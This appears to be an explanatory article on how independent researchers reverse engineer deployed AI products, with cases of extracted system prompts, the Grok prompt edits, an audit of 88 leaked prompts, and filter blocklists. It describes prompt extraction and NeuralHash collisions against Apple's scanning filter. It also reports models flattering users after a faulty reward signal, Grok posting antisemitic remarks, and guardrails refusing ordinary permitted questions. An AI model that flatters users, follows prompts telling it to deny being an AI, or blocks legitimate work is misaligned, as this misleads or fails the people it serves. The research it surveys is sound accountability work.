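# Reverse engineering of deployed AI by independent researchers: findings, legal risks and safe harbours

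## What is hidden in a deployed AI product, and who examines it

AI products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a trained model and the software around it. The companies that run them add written instructions, filters and settings, most of which users never see. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product operates by examining it from outside, without the maker's documents. For AI products, this means identifying the hidden parts and how they affect the answers. Independent researchers, who neither work for the company nor act at its invitation, do much of this work. Some of their findings have led companies to explain or change their products, but the researchers may be breaking a contract, and possibly a law.

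### The path of a single message

Suppose someone asks a chatbot app on their phone about mixing two medicines. The app runs on the phone, so its files are stored there and someone with enough skill can examine them. The app sends the question to the company's computers, which do the rest of the processing. Software that runs on a company's machines and that people reach through an account is called a hosted service, and its users never have a copy of it.

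On the company's side, the question usually passes through a filter, a separate program that checks a model's input or output and can block or alter it. The simplest filters compare the text with a blocklist, a list of banned words, names or patterns. Others are classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) or second language models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) includes an example from the chip maker Nvidia, whose toolkit has a separate language model judge, yes or no, whether a message would lead the main model to break its rules. In a sample of 200 requests, the toolkit blocked 97 to 99% of the harmful ones and 2 to 5% of the legitimate ones, so an innocent question about medicines has some chance of being refused. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of its 2026 models, and acknowledges on its help pages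 that the classifiers produce false positives.

The system prompt is text that the operator places before a user's conversation to steer the model. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes a hierarchy of authority. The model's developer sets ground rules that nobody lower down can override. The deployer, a business that builds a service on the model, adds its own instructions. Users can sometimes choose a persona or write preferences, which rank lowest. Editing a system prompt changes the model's behaviour at once, without retraining. xAI edited the prompt of its chatbot Grok several times within one week of July 2025. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential and instruct the model to do the same. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge legitimate reasons for this, including protecting proprietary methods and making safety rules harder to get around.

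A deployed product may also hide which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it confirmed that the version in ChatGPT was a group of models behind a router, a program that picks which one responds. William Falcon, head of Lightning AI, told Fortune (2025) that the idea was years old and that outsiders could not rule out that GPT-4 had worked the same way. Companies differ in how much of this routing they show. When Fable 5 passes a risky request to a weaker model, the user gets a notice, according to the 2026 article *Behold Mythos!*. But ChatGPT moved emotional conversations to a stricter model without notice, The Decoder reported. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI's Nick Turley replied that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

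A menu of models only partly shows users which model they are using, because defaults can differ between customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for autumn 2026 mention that some paying subscribers may see a different model and effort level in their presets from the usual ones. The product's hidden configuration consists of whichever of these settings the company does not disclose, including which model answers, when the router diverts a request, and which features are on.

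The trained model then writes the reply. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and on how the developer adjusted them afterwards. The model name in the menu is only a rough guide to that behaviour. For example, OpenAI changed the style and pacing of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 but kept the name, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Finally, an output filter may check the reply before it reaches the phone. The order of these steps varies between products, and some products omit a step.

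| Layer | Where it runs | Who can change it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | The user's phone, computer or browser | The company, through updates | The screen and the visible settings |
| Input filter | The company's servers | The company | Nothing, unless it blocks or diverts the message |
| System prompt | The company's servers | Developer and deployer; users only at the lowest rank | Its effects, and the text where a company publishes it |
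| Choice of model | The company's servers | The company; the user, where there is a menu | A model name, sometimes a notice of a switch |
| Trained model | The company's servers | The developer | A name and the replies |
| Output filter | The company's servers | The company | The finished reply, or a refusal in its place |

The Copyright Office described part of this structure when it recommended against an exemption that researchers had requested from the US ban on bypassing access controls. It sorted the guardrails of AI systems into three categories: external filters, prompts, and alignment training, which is further training to bring a model's behaviour into line with human values and intentions. The choice of model is not on the list, but that layer has since become a safeguard too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Fable 5 hands certain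 questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to less capable models.

A refusal is therefore hard to interpret. If the chatbot declines the question about medicines, the cause could be either filter, a line in the system prompt, a switch to a stricter model, or the model's own training. The user may see the same wording in every case. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute behaviour to the model when it comes from the model's instructions. Outside investigators face the same difficulty.

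### Reverse engineering and its neighbours

Columbia Journalism Review's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2014), a report by the journalism scholar Nicholas Diakopoulos, describes reverse engineering as rigorous examination that produces a model of how a system works. The most direct method for an AI product is extraction, which means recovering hidden text or settings from the running product or from files shipped to users. Successful extraction gives the researcher the instruction itself, unless the AI model made it up.

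A black-box test draws conclusions from a system's inputs and outputs alone. In 2013 Wall Street Journal reporters simulated visits to online shops from different places and with different browsing histories. At the office-supplies chain Staples, the distance to a rival's store explained about 90% of the pattern in prices. Diakopoulos counts such tests as reverse engineering, which seems right, but they provide weaker evidence than a recovered document. For example, the newsroom ProPublica collected thousands of emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign and survey answers from their recipients, and reported that in one instance the campaign was targeting people by age. After the election the reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which happened to correlate with age.

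Hidden facts also come out without reverse engineering. A company may leak material by accident, for example by posting an internal document on a public page. The distinction is less clear when a company accidentally leaves internal settings in an app's files, because finding them takes work. Whistleblowers reveal what they learned as insiders. In 2012 the office that oversees US intelligence reported that it had carried out no data mining, but the documents that Edward Snowden leaked gave a conflicting picture of data mining at the National Security Agency.

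Invited evaluation happens with the company's permission. One example is a bias bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders who report unfair outputs. Such programmes can find real faults, but the company decides who may examine the product and what they may examine.

### When a finding holds a company to account

Publishing a hidden instruction makes a product more transparent, but accountability requires more, at least under the definition public administration scholar Mark Bovens gave in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He describes a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament or a single journalist. The consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Someone other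 than the forum may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it. If no consequences are possible, then in Bovens' view the actor is merely providing information.

By this test, a website of extracted system prompts becomes part of an accountability channel only when a finding reaches a public or an authority that can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, and the obligation to answer in his scheme fits private companies awkwardly, since a company can often ignore a stranger's post. He does accept informal obligations, such as those that lead officials to hold press conferences, so pressure from customers might be enough. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by the pseudonymous writer lex-au (2025), reports that users made ChatGPT's silent switching public in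 September 2025 and that OpenAI responded the next day. However, customers cannot compel an answer as a court can.

Diakopoulos argues for an adversarial approach because companies have good reasons to stay silent. Disclosure may reveal trade secrets, damage a company's reputation, or help people game the system. The last risk is just as great when outsiders do the disclosing. If they publish a blocklist, users learn what the filter does, but people who want to get past it also learn which words to avoid.

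Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent outside AI. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, analysed the cars' emissions in 2014 (DieselNet, *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). Their results led federal and Californian regulators to demand an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained "defeat devices", software that turned on full emission controls only when it detected an official test (California Air Resources Board, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*). On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The consequences included a guilty plea, a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*).

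Reverse engineering of the code came after the admission and showed how the deception worked. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues analysed 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. They argue that a standard emissions test could hardly have exposed it, because the software was built to recognise that test. Their method transfers poorly to AI. Engine software is stored in the car, and copies circulated among enthusiasts and repair shops, along with some of the supplier's technical documents. The app is the only layer of a hosted chatbot that reaches the user's device.

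### Who does the work, and what they risk

Hobbyists do much of the work of collecting system prompts, and Neumann and colleagues describe active online communities that extract and share them. Hobbyists' work is fast but uneven. For example, lex-au self-published an investigation of ChatGPT's router that took place on a single day. It is a useful record of what users noticed, but weak evidence of why OpenAI built the router.

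Security researchers bring practices from an older field, such as coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the company first and publish after an agreed or fixed time. Academics bring larger samples and published methods, but their work depends on keeping their accounts. According to a paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that the Copyright Office quotes, independent evaluation has concentrated on Meta's open models because researchers can download and test them without risking loss of access. Researchers from different groups also work together. The team that reverse engineered Volkswagen's software combined two universities with an independent researcher, Felix Domke, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

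Journalists choose their targets by how much they affect the public. In *The Algorithms Beat*, Diakopoulos points to ProPublica's 2016 investigation of racial bias in software that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Competitors may want to copy a feature or train a cheaper model on a rival's answers (distillation), and Fable 5's classifiers flag requests of that second kind. Competitors also make things harder for everyone else who examines these products, because a long run of systematic queries can look much the same whether it comes from a rival or a university.

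A few terms are needed to explain the legal risks. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts with the company when opening an account, and the company can close the account if the user breaches them. In copyright law, an access control is a technical measure, such as a password, that a person must satisfy before reaching a protected work. Circumvention means bypassing, removing or disabling an access control without the copyright owner's authority. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect.

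Researchers have asked for a legal safe harbour, which is a promise or rule that research meeting set conditions will not lead to legal action. They have also asked for a technical safe harbour, which is a commitment that they will not lose their accounts or access because of such research. Longpre and colleagues argue that legal protection is insufficient by itself, because a company that has promised not to sue can still close an account. According to the Copyright Office's record, a team testing how easily chatbots could be led to break their rules left Baidu's Ernie out of its main study, partly because the chatbot was built for Chinese and partly because repeated attempts led to account suspension.

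## What extracted system prompts have revealed

Outsiders can interpret the system prompt more easily than any other hidden part of an AI product, because companies write it in ordinary language. Since early 2023, students, hobbyists and journalists have published the prompts of dozens of products. In a few cases the company confirmed the text, explained it or changed it. In two of those cases, the first public commentators blamed the wrong lines.

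### Bing Chat, February 2023

Days after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search chatbot, the student Kevin Liu published what appeared to be its instructions. They included an internal name, Sydney, which the chatbot was not to disclose. The passages Willison (2023) quoted also required Sydney to refuse to write jokes, poems or code for influential politicians, and to refuse requests for its rules on the ground that they were "confidential and permanent". WinBuzzer (2023) also listed rules against infringing the copyright of books or song lyrics and against jokes that could hurt a group of people.

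A second student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the instructions separately, and on 14 February a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that Liu's text was genuine, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Some readers had suspected that the model invented the rules, since language models can produce plausible fakes. Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, described the supposedly permanent rules as part of an evolving list of controls. She added that Sydney was the code name of an earlier chat project, BGR reported.

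Within days, Microsoft apparently blocked the method used to extract the prompt. Little in the rules was embarrassing, and the finding mattered mostly as an early, confirmed example of a company instructing a chatbot how to behave and telling it to keep those instructions secret.

### Grok, February 2025

Two years later, an X user who goes by Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instructions behind Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. According to VentureBeat, one line directed the model to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

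Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and later added that this person came from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also called the change obviously out of line with xAI's values, and the company reversed it after users reported it, according to The Decoder (2025). When reporters at Futurism checked, the instruction was gone, and they received a reply from Grok that people frequently identify Musk as one of the most significant spreaders of disinformation on X.

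This case is an excellent example of accountability. An outsider found a line that protected the owner's reputation, the company admitted it and removed it, and journalists checked the result. It helped that xAI was not trying to hide Grok's prompt at the time. However, the prompt could not show who wanted the line. The public has only Babuschkin's word that one employee acted alone, and even if that is true, xAI had let a single person change which sources its chatbot would use on a political question.

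### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company edited the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous model the next day.

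Willison asked whether anyone had kept the prompt from before and after the edit. A pseudonymous hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had both versions, and Willison (2025) published the differences in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The older prompt instructed ChatGPT to match the user's "vibe" and tone. The replacement instructed it to be warm but honest and to avoid sycophantic flattery. The older prompt seemed the obvious cause of the flattery, and OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had encouraged that reading by writing that the company launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) also reported that Pliny's comparison had identified changes that could have caused the flattery.

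Willison soon added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" phrase as the cause of the sycophancy, and that other observers remembered the phrase from much earlier versions. The prompt edit was a stopgap while OpenAI replaced the model. In its fuller account, OpenAI said the likely cause was in training, where a reward signal scores a model's answers and so determines which habits it learns. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes, which together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

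Pliny's texts were evidently authentic and the comparison was accurate. The error was to infer that the line caused the fault because OpenAI changed it. A company in a hurry edits the prompt wherever the fault lies, because it can do so in minutes.

The extraction also contributed little to the fix, since OpenAI had patched the prompt before Willison published anything. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to revise both its training methods and its system prompts. The company later promised to treat model behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates. User complaints and OpenAI's own monitoring more likely prompted these promises than the extraction did.

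### Grok again, May to August 2025

In mid-May 2025 Grok began answering innocuous questions on X with material about the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI itself disclosed the instruction after the strange replies had come to light. It stated that someone had made an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to IT-Online's report of the statement, xAI said the modification directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated the company's policies and core values. Gizmodo remarked that the explanation raised more questions, beginning with who had made the change.

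xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on every change. It also promised a team to watch for bad answers around the clock and new checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that a review process already existed and that the person responsible had got round it. Since xAI had blamed a rogue edit in February too, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out, its controls had now failed twice in three months.

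The decision to publish is the largest lasting change from these cases. It made xAI and Anthropic the two companies that shared their main chatbots' prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not share theirs.

xAI's publication of Grok's prompts made the next episode easier to follow, but not to explain. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in early July users noticed new instructions directing Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Another new line encouraged politically incorrect claims so long as they were well substantiated. That week Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison first guessed that these two lines had caused the problem. In its post-mortem, xAI blamed different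 text, including a line about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, which was missing from the prompts it had published.

The programmer Ian Bicking thought Willison's guess that an edit to the prompt was to blame was credulous, because a small edit could not push other companies' models into racism. Willison accepted the point, but added that if the edit did unlock the behaviour, xAI had been less strict about safety than its rivals. Within days xAI changed the prompt again, partly because Grok had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering.

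In August the Grok website exposed the prompts for several personas, including a doctor, a therapist and a romantic anime character. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes one persona instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. People who choose to talk to a conspiracy theorist presumably expect conspiracy theories, so this is quite different from a hidden slant in the main product. But the persona could play that part without being told to convince users.

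### Goblins, April 2026

One case from 2026 required no extraction, because OpenAI had posted the instructions of its coding agent Codex on GitHub with the program's source code. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* drew attention to a line forbidding the GPT-5.5 model to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. So many people were soon discussing the line that OpenAI felt the need to explain it, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*.

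OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the training datasets OpenAI audited, the reward signal for that personality scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers given without that personality. Some of the model's output that mentioned goblins went into later training data, which reinforced the habit.

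OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company added the line to Codex as a patch. Without this history, the line looks arbitrary. Like the edit to ChatGPT's prompt a year earlier, it was a sign of a fault in training that nobody could have diagnosed from the prompt alone.

### An audit of 88 products

Cases that make the news cannot show how often a system prompt works against users. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this across 88 commercial products: 37 general chatbots, 25 coding assistants, 12 specialised applications, 9 autonomous agents and 5 search or research tools. They took the prompts from six public GitHub collections of leaked or disclosed text and did not extract any themselves. They judged each prompt on eight dimensions, which they tie to articles of the Universal Declaration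 of Human Rights.

| Dimension | What the auditors looked for | An instruction they scored as problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Whether the model admits to being an AI | Never to say that it is an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Honesty, including about uncertainty | To skip a step that makes no sense and not tell the user |
| Privacy | Restraint and openness in using personal data | To work personal information into replies without explanation |
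| Action safety | Care when running commands or changing files | To assume that a command worked when the expected output is missing |
| User agency | Respect for the user's choices, without manipulation | To steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
| Unsafe requests | Refusal of harmful requests | To place no limits on dark or violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Help for users in danger or distress | To refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
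| Fairness | Neutrality and freedom from discrimination | To consider itself uncensored, even when offensive |

Lin and colleagues scored short passages, usually single sentences. A passage scored +1 if it protected users on a given dimension and −1 if it worked against them. They left out instructions that define a product's basic function, such as an order to save the user's preferences with a memory tool, but scored ethical additions to those instructions, such as a ban on saving sensitive information. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the labels, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts reviewed what remained. The experts kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

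The final data contain 1,818 distinct passages, some of them scored on several dimensions, for a total of 2,420 scores. Lin and colleagues do not reconcile these figures with the 3,249 instructions given in the abstract. Of the scores, 2,346 are protective and 74, or about 3%, are problematic. The result looks much worse when counted by product, because those 74 are spread over 34 of the 88 products, or 38.6%. Both percentages are correct, and anyone quoting one should probably quote the other. All but one of the products had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 had them on all eight dimensions.

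Problems were most common in user agency, where 18.2% of products had at least one, and truthfulness, where 14.8% did. The user agency figure largely reflects coding assistants and autonomous agents instructed to carry out planned actions without asking the user first. This is a real risk, but it is also what many people want from such a tool.

Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts are becoming more protective. The average number of protective instructions per product rose from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 by late 2025. But average prompt length grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so protective instructions per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction is better evidence of improvement. It fell from 67% in the first quarter of 2025 to 19% in the third, then rose to 29% in the fourth.

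The ranking of companies also needs care. Anthropic leads with an average of 62.3 protective scores per product and 0.1 problematic ones. The chatbot company Venice ranks last, with 2.0 protective scores and 3.0 problematic ones. Counting scores favours long prompts, and Anthropic's are among the longest. Anthropic's model also proposed the labels, though the human screening should have limited any bias from that. The standard for "protective" is low, since an instruction to adapt the tone while staying polite and neutral earns a point for fairness. Nearly all the prompts contain at least one protective instruction, but with so low a standard this is weak evidence of protection.

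The audit's weakest part is its data. Only 50 of the 88 prompts had a counterpart for the same product in another collection, and only 22 of those overlapped by more than 70%. Lin and colleagues plausibly attribute the low overlaps to version differences and to how much surrounding text each collector recorded. For the other 38 prompts, the audit relies on the maintainers' assurance that they repeat each extraction and check that the results agree. The sample may also overrepresent products whose prompts are easy to extract, and it includes successive generations of Claude, GPT and Grok, so the 88 prompts do not all come from separate products. The 38.6% figure therefore describes the prompts hobbyists have collected fairly well, but it is only a rough estimate for the wider market.

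Scoring the text also doesn't measure how much the wording changes a chatbot's answers. A May 2026 Washington Post article by Kevin Schaul let readers test this by modifying a system prompt and watching the AI's responses change, according to RC Trust (2026), the research centre where Neumann works. The article also drew on the study by Neumann and colleagues, who analysed 1,309 real prompts and surveyed users about them. Of the participants, 89% wanted more transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them.

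### Which kinds of instruction are common

The longest extracted prompts, at least, consist mostly of ordinary product instructions. O'Reilly reported that the copy of Claude's prompt one hobbyist obtained in May 2025 was 16,739 words long, compared with 2,218 for a ChatGPT model of the time. The same analyst's *Explaining System Prompts & Recent Writing* (dbreunig, 2025) describes Claude's prompt as "mostly about tools", meaning functions such as web search that the model can call on. Sometimes such instructions make up a whole feature. ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions and refuses to do their homework, runs on about a page of instructions that Willison recovered in July 2025. OpenAI had announced that the feature worked this way.

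Safety rules are also common, but companies differ in how much they write. In the audit by Lin and colleagues, only about 60% of products had a protective instruction on handling unsafe requests. A 2026 comparison by AI World found that Claude Fable 5's prompt had around 2,500 words on safety restrictions and user well-being, while GPT-5.6's had roughly 300 words on what its shopping feature may sell and Grok's was minimal throughout. A product with a short prompt may still be safe, because the company can put the same rules into its filters or training.

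System prompts often order the chatbot to keep the prompt itself secret. Anand found such orders in three of five leading chatbots (*Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots*, undated blog post). The hidden text can be quite harmless. In August 2025 Willison reported that GPT-5 appeared to receive a hidden prompt even when outside developers supplied their own. The extracted copy, which Willison thought accurate but could not confirm, mostly set the date and the format and default length of answers. Orders to deceive users about the conversation itself, such as whether they are talking to a machine or how it uses their data, are more serious and less common. In the AISPA audit, fewer than 15% of products had a problematic instruction on identity, and fewer than 15% had one on privacy.

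Political slant is rare, and the confirmed examples come overwhelmingly from Grok. Lin and colleagues counted four problematic instructions in the first Grok prompt they examined and six in the second, though not all were political. The count fell to zero by Grok 4 and rose to two in Grok 4.2. They also placed 29 passages from 15 products in a grey area, including instructions to avoid "woke" answers. Explicit demands for neutrality now seem to be the more common kind of political instruction. *The instructions behind the machine*, a study by the company Billions Network, is not a strong source, but it finds the most such language in Claude's prompts and Grok's later ones.

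Confirmed commercial steering is rarer still. None of the cases above involved an instruction to recommend the company's own products or an advertiser's. The closest example is text that seems designed to keep people talking, such as a prompt in the AISPA collection that presents the model as a friend and forbids it ever to suggest ending the conversation. Commercial steering may seem rare partly because of where people have looked. None of the eight AISPA dimensions deals specifically with advertising or favouritism towards the company, so an instruction to prefer a business partner's products could go unscored if it contained no obvious falsehood or manipulation.

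### The objection that prompts are mundane

Anyone who reads a whole system prompt after seeing the headlines will probably find it dull, and some conclude that publishing the striking lines misleads people. There is some support for this view in the AISPA audit, where only 3% of scores were problematic. The scores exclude basic product instructions, so the problematic share of all prompt text must be smaller.

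A notice in Claude Opus 5's prompt, which Willison quoted in August 2026, shows how selective quotation could mislead. The notice is about the US export controls that led Anthropic to suspend two other models in June. A critic could truthfully report that Anthropic directs Claude to refer people to the company's own statement about a dispute with the government, which sounds like public relations. The rest of the notice gives the dates, explains that the events came after Claude's training data ended, and tells Claude to confirm the suspension, keep its opinions to itself and check for newer information. Read in full, the notice seems mainly intended to stop the model from denying that the suspension happened.

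Billions Network also cautions that a model's behaviour can differ from its instructions. A model may give careful answers under a permissive prompt or ignore a strict one. A quoted line is therefore good evidence of what a company asked the model to do, but weaker evidence of what users received.

These are sound reasons to distrust a quotation on its own, but they don't make the serious findings less important. The line that shielded Musk and Trump was only about ten words long, but it mattered however little of the prompt it filled. A long contract can be mostly routine and still contain one clause that the other party would never have accepted. The objection applies more to how people present a finding, and printing the whole prompt next to the quoted line would answer most of it. Some mistakes would remain, since readers could still blame the wrong sentence even after Willison had posted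 both ChatGPT prompts.

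## What has been learned about filters and blocklists

A recovered filter rule is stronger evidence of what users could not do than a recovered system prompt instruction, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot bypass a filter that blocks its reply. Filters are usually harder to recover than prompts, though, and how much an outsider can learn depends on how the filter works.

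### How filters work

A keyword filter blocks every message that contains a word on its blocklist, whatever the other words are. If "kill" is on the list, the filter blocks a gardener's question to a chatbot, "How do I kill the slugs near my children's sandpit?" Crude versions also match parts of words, so a ban on "kill" would block "skill" too.

A trained classifier scores each new message instead of checking it against a list. Its developers train it on examples labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and the score is roughly an estimate of how likely the message is to be harmful. The company chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks anything that scores above it. A classifier trained on plenty of gardening questions would probably pass one that contains both "kill" and "children", but another might give a high score to any sentence with both words. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful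 messages but also more harmless ones. There is no written rule to recover, so even the developer has to test the classifier to learn what it blocks.

Hash matching is mostly used for images. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel completely changes an ordinary hash, whereas a perceptual hash gives similar pictures the same or similar codes. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, describes the usual steps. The program resizes the image to a standard format, extracts features with a fixed formula or a neural network, turns those features into a string of bits, and compares the string with the hashes of known illegal images. If the gardener attached a photo of the sandpit, the filter would block it only if its hash happened to match one of those, which is called a collision.

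### Copilot's list of words

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, came with a hidden blocklist. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that it contained 1,170 words, stored as hashes so that nobody could simply read them. Most of the attention went to the inoffensive words, which, according to NYU Tandon's *Banned*, included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot would not respond to these words or produce them.

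Dolan-Gavitt described the method as "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries were there to avoid embarrassment rather than to shield users from offensive text. He may well be right, but this is a guess about motive, because the list doesn't include reasons for its entries.

In a GitHub forum thread, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, one programmer reported that Copilot stopped making suggestions in code containing words such as "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Another user worked in the fashion industry, where age and gender are ordinary product data. GitHub tells customers that Copilot checks its suggestions for toxic language and truncates or discards those that fail, but customers would not expect a clothing database to trigger this check.

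### The names ChatGPT would not write

Around the start of December 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the chatbot stopped with an error when it was about to write the name "David Mayer". They soon found other names with the same effect. In *3rd December 2024*, Willison (2024) listed six, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. He noted that the error occurred only in the ChatGPT apps and not when developers used OpenAI's models through the API, the interface for connecting other software. This is good evidence that the block was a filter in the consumer product and not something the models had learned.

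The reason for the block is less certain. Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?* reports that Hood, an Australian mayor, took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been arrested for bribery. 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* recounts that Turley, a law professor, complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* argues that OpenAI hard-coded the blocks to avoid legal threats. A Techdirt reader noticed the problem with Hood's name a year and a half before the Mayer story, about a month after Hood threatened to sue.

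OpenAI blamed a privacy tool for blocking the name "David Mayer" in ChatGPT, according to a news report quoted by Mind Matters. The company fixed the problem for that name, but The Independent reported in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* that other names still triggered an error and that OpenAI would not explain why.

The legal explanation fits most of the names, and a company that cannot stop its model from generating false claims about crimes has an understandable reason to block a name. But the filter matched names rather than people, so it also affected every other David Faber. It also prevented users from asking ChatGPT about Turley and Zittrain, two critics who have written extensively about the chatbot.

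### Apple Intelligence

Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, runs partly on the user's device, so some of its safety rules are there too. Willison (2024), in *6th August 2024*, discussed a set of Apple's prompts that included an image safety filter, which had a language model label requests as safe or unsafe. He expected people to fool it easily.

In 2025 someone published a larger set of decrypted safety files. The lawfulness of decrypting files on one's own device is disputed. Public evidence about the files' contents is limited, and much of it comes from anonymous readers. In a forum thread called *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, one commenter found slurs and insults that the image generator would apparently refuse to draw. Another reported that the American filter for suggested email replies banned phrases including "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and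 that the Danish filter banned the same phrases in Danish. This commenter expected a Danish list to reflect Danish prejudices, and concluded that Apple only wanted to avoid bad press in America. That conclusion seems too strong, because translating an existing list is also the easiest way to cover a new language.

Apple's developer forum has better evidence of how the company's filters affect people, although these may not be the filters in the published files. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, developers testing Apple's on-device model reported that its guardrails blocked summaries of mainstream political news and questions about purifying water on a camping trip. In one test version, the model refused to name the capital of France but answered the same question about the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next version fixed this. Apple's staff apologised, said they were working to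 reduce false positives, and asked developers to report their language and region settings because these influence the guardrails.

False positives continued into 2026. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, a developer reported that a snooker app could not answer questions about Judd Trump, a leading player. A keyword rule for the surname is the more obvious explanation, though a classifier trained to avoid American politics could make the same mistake. The developer could not tell from the error alone which one caused the block.

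### NeuralHash and Apple's scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photos being uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. The iPhone would compute each photo's hash using a program called NeuralHash. On 18 August a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar said they had reverse engineered NeuralHash from code already present in iPhone software. Another user then produced two different images with the same hash, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021).

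Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. It added that an account would need 30 matches before a second, secret program on Apple's servers checked the results and a person then reviewed them. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too. The researcher Nicholas Weaver thought that the most an attacker could do was annoy Apple's reviewers with garbage images. *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, concluded "Not much", since collisions were no surprise. Weaver's point about false accusations was a good one, provided the later checks worked, but no outsider could examine those checks.

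Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had abandoned it, as TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) records. Apple's explanation gives little reason to credit the reverse engineers. In a letter to a child safety group, Apple (2023) wrote that scanning would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other content, such as political activity. It mentioned mistaken matches only briefly, citing other platforms, and did not mention NeuralHash. Privacy advocates had been making the broader argument all along. The decision to drop scanning has also drawn criticism, and in February 2026 the West Virginia Attorney General sued Apple for allowing people to store and share child sexual abuse images.

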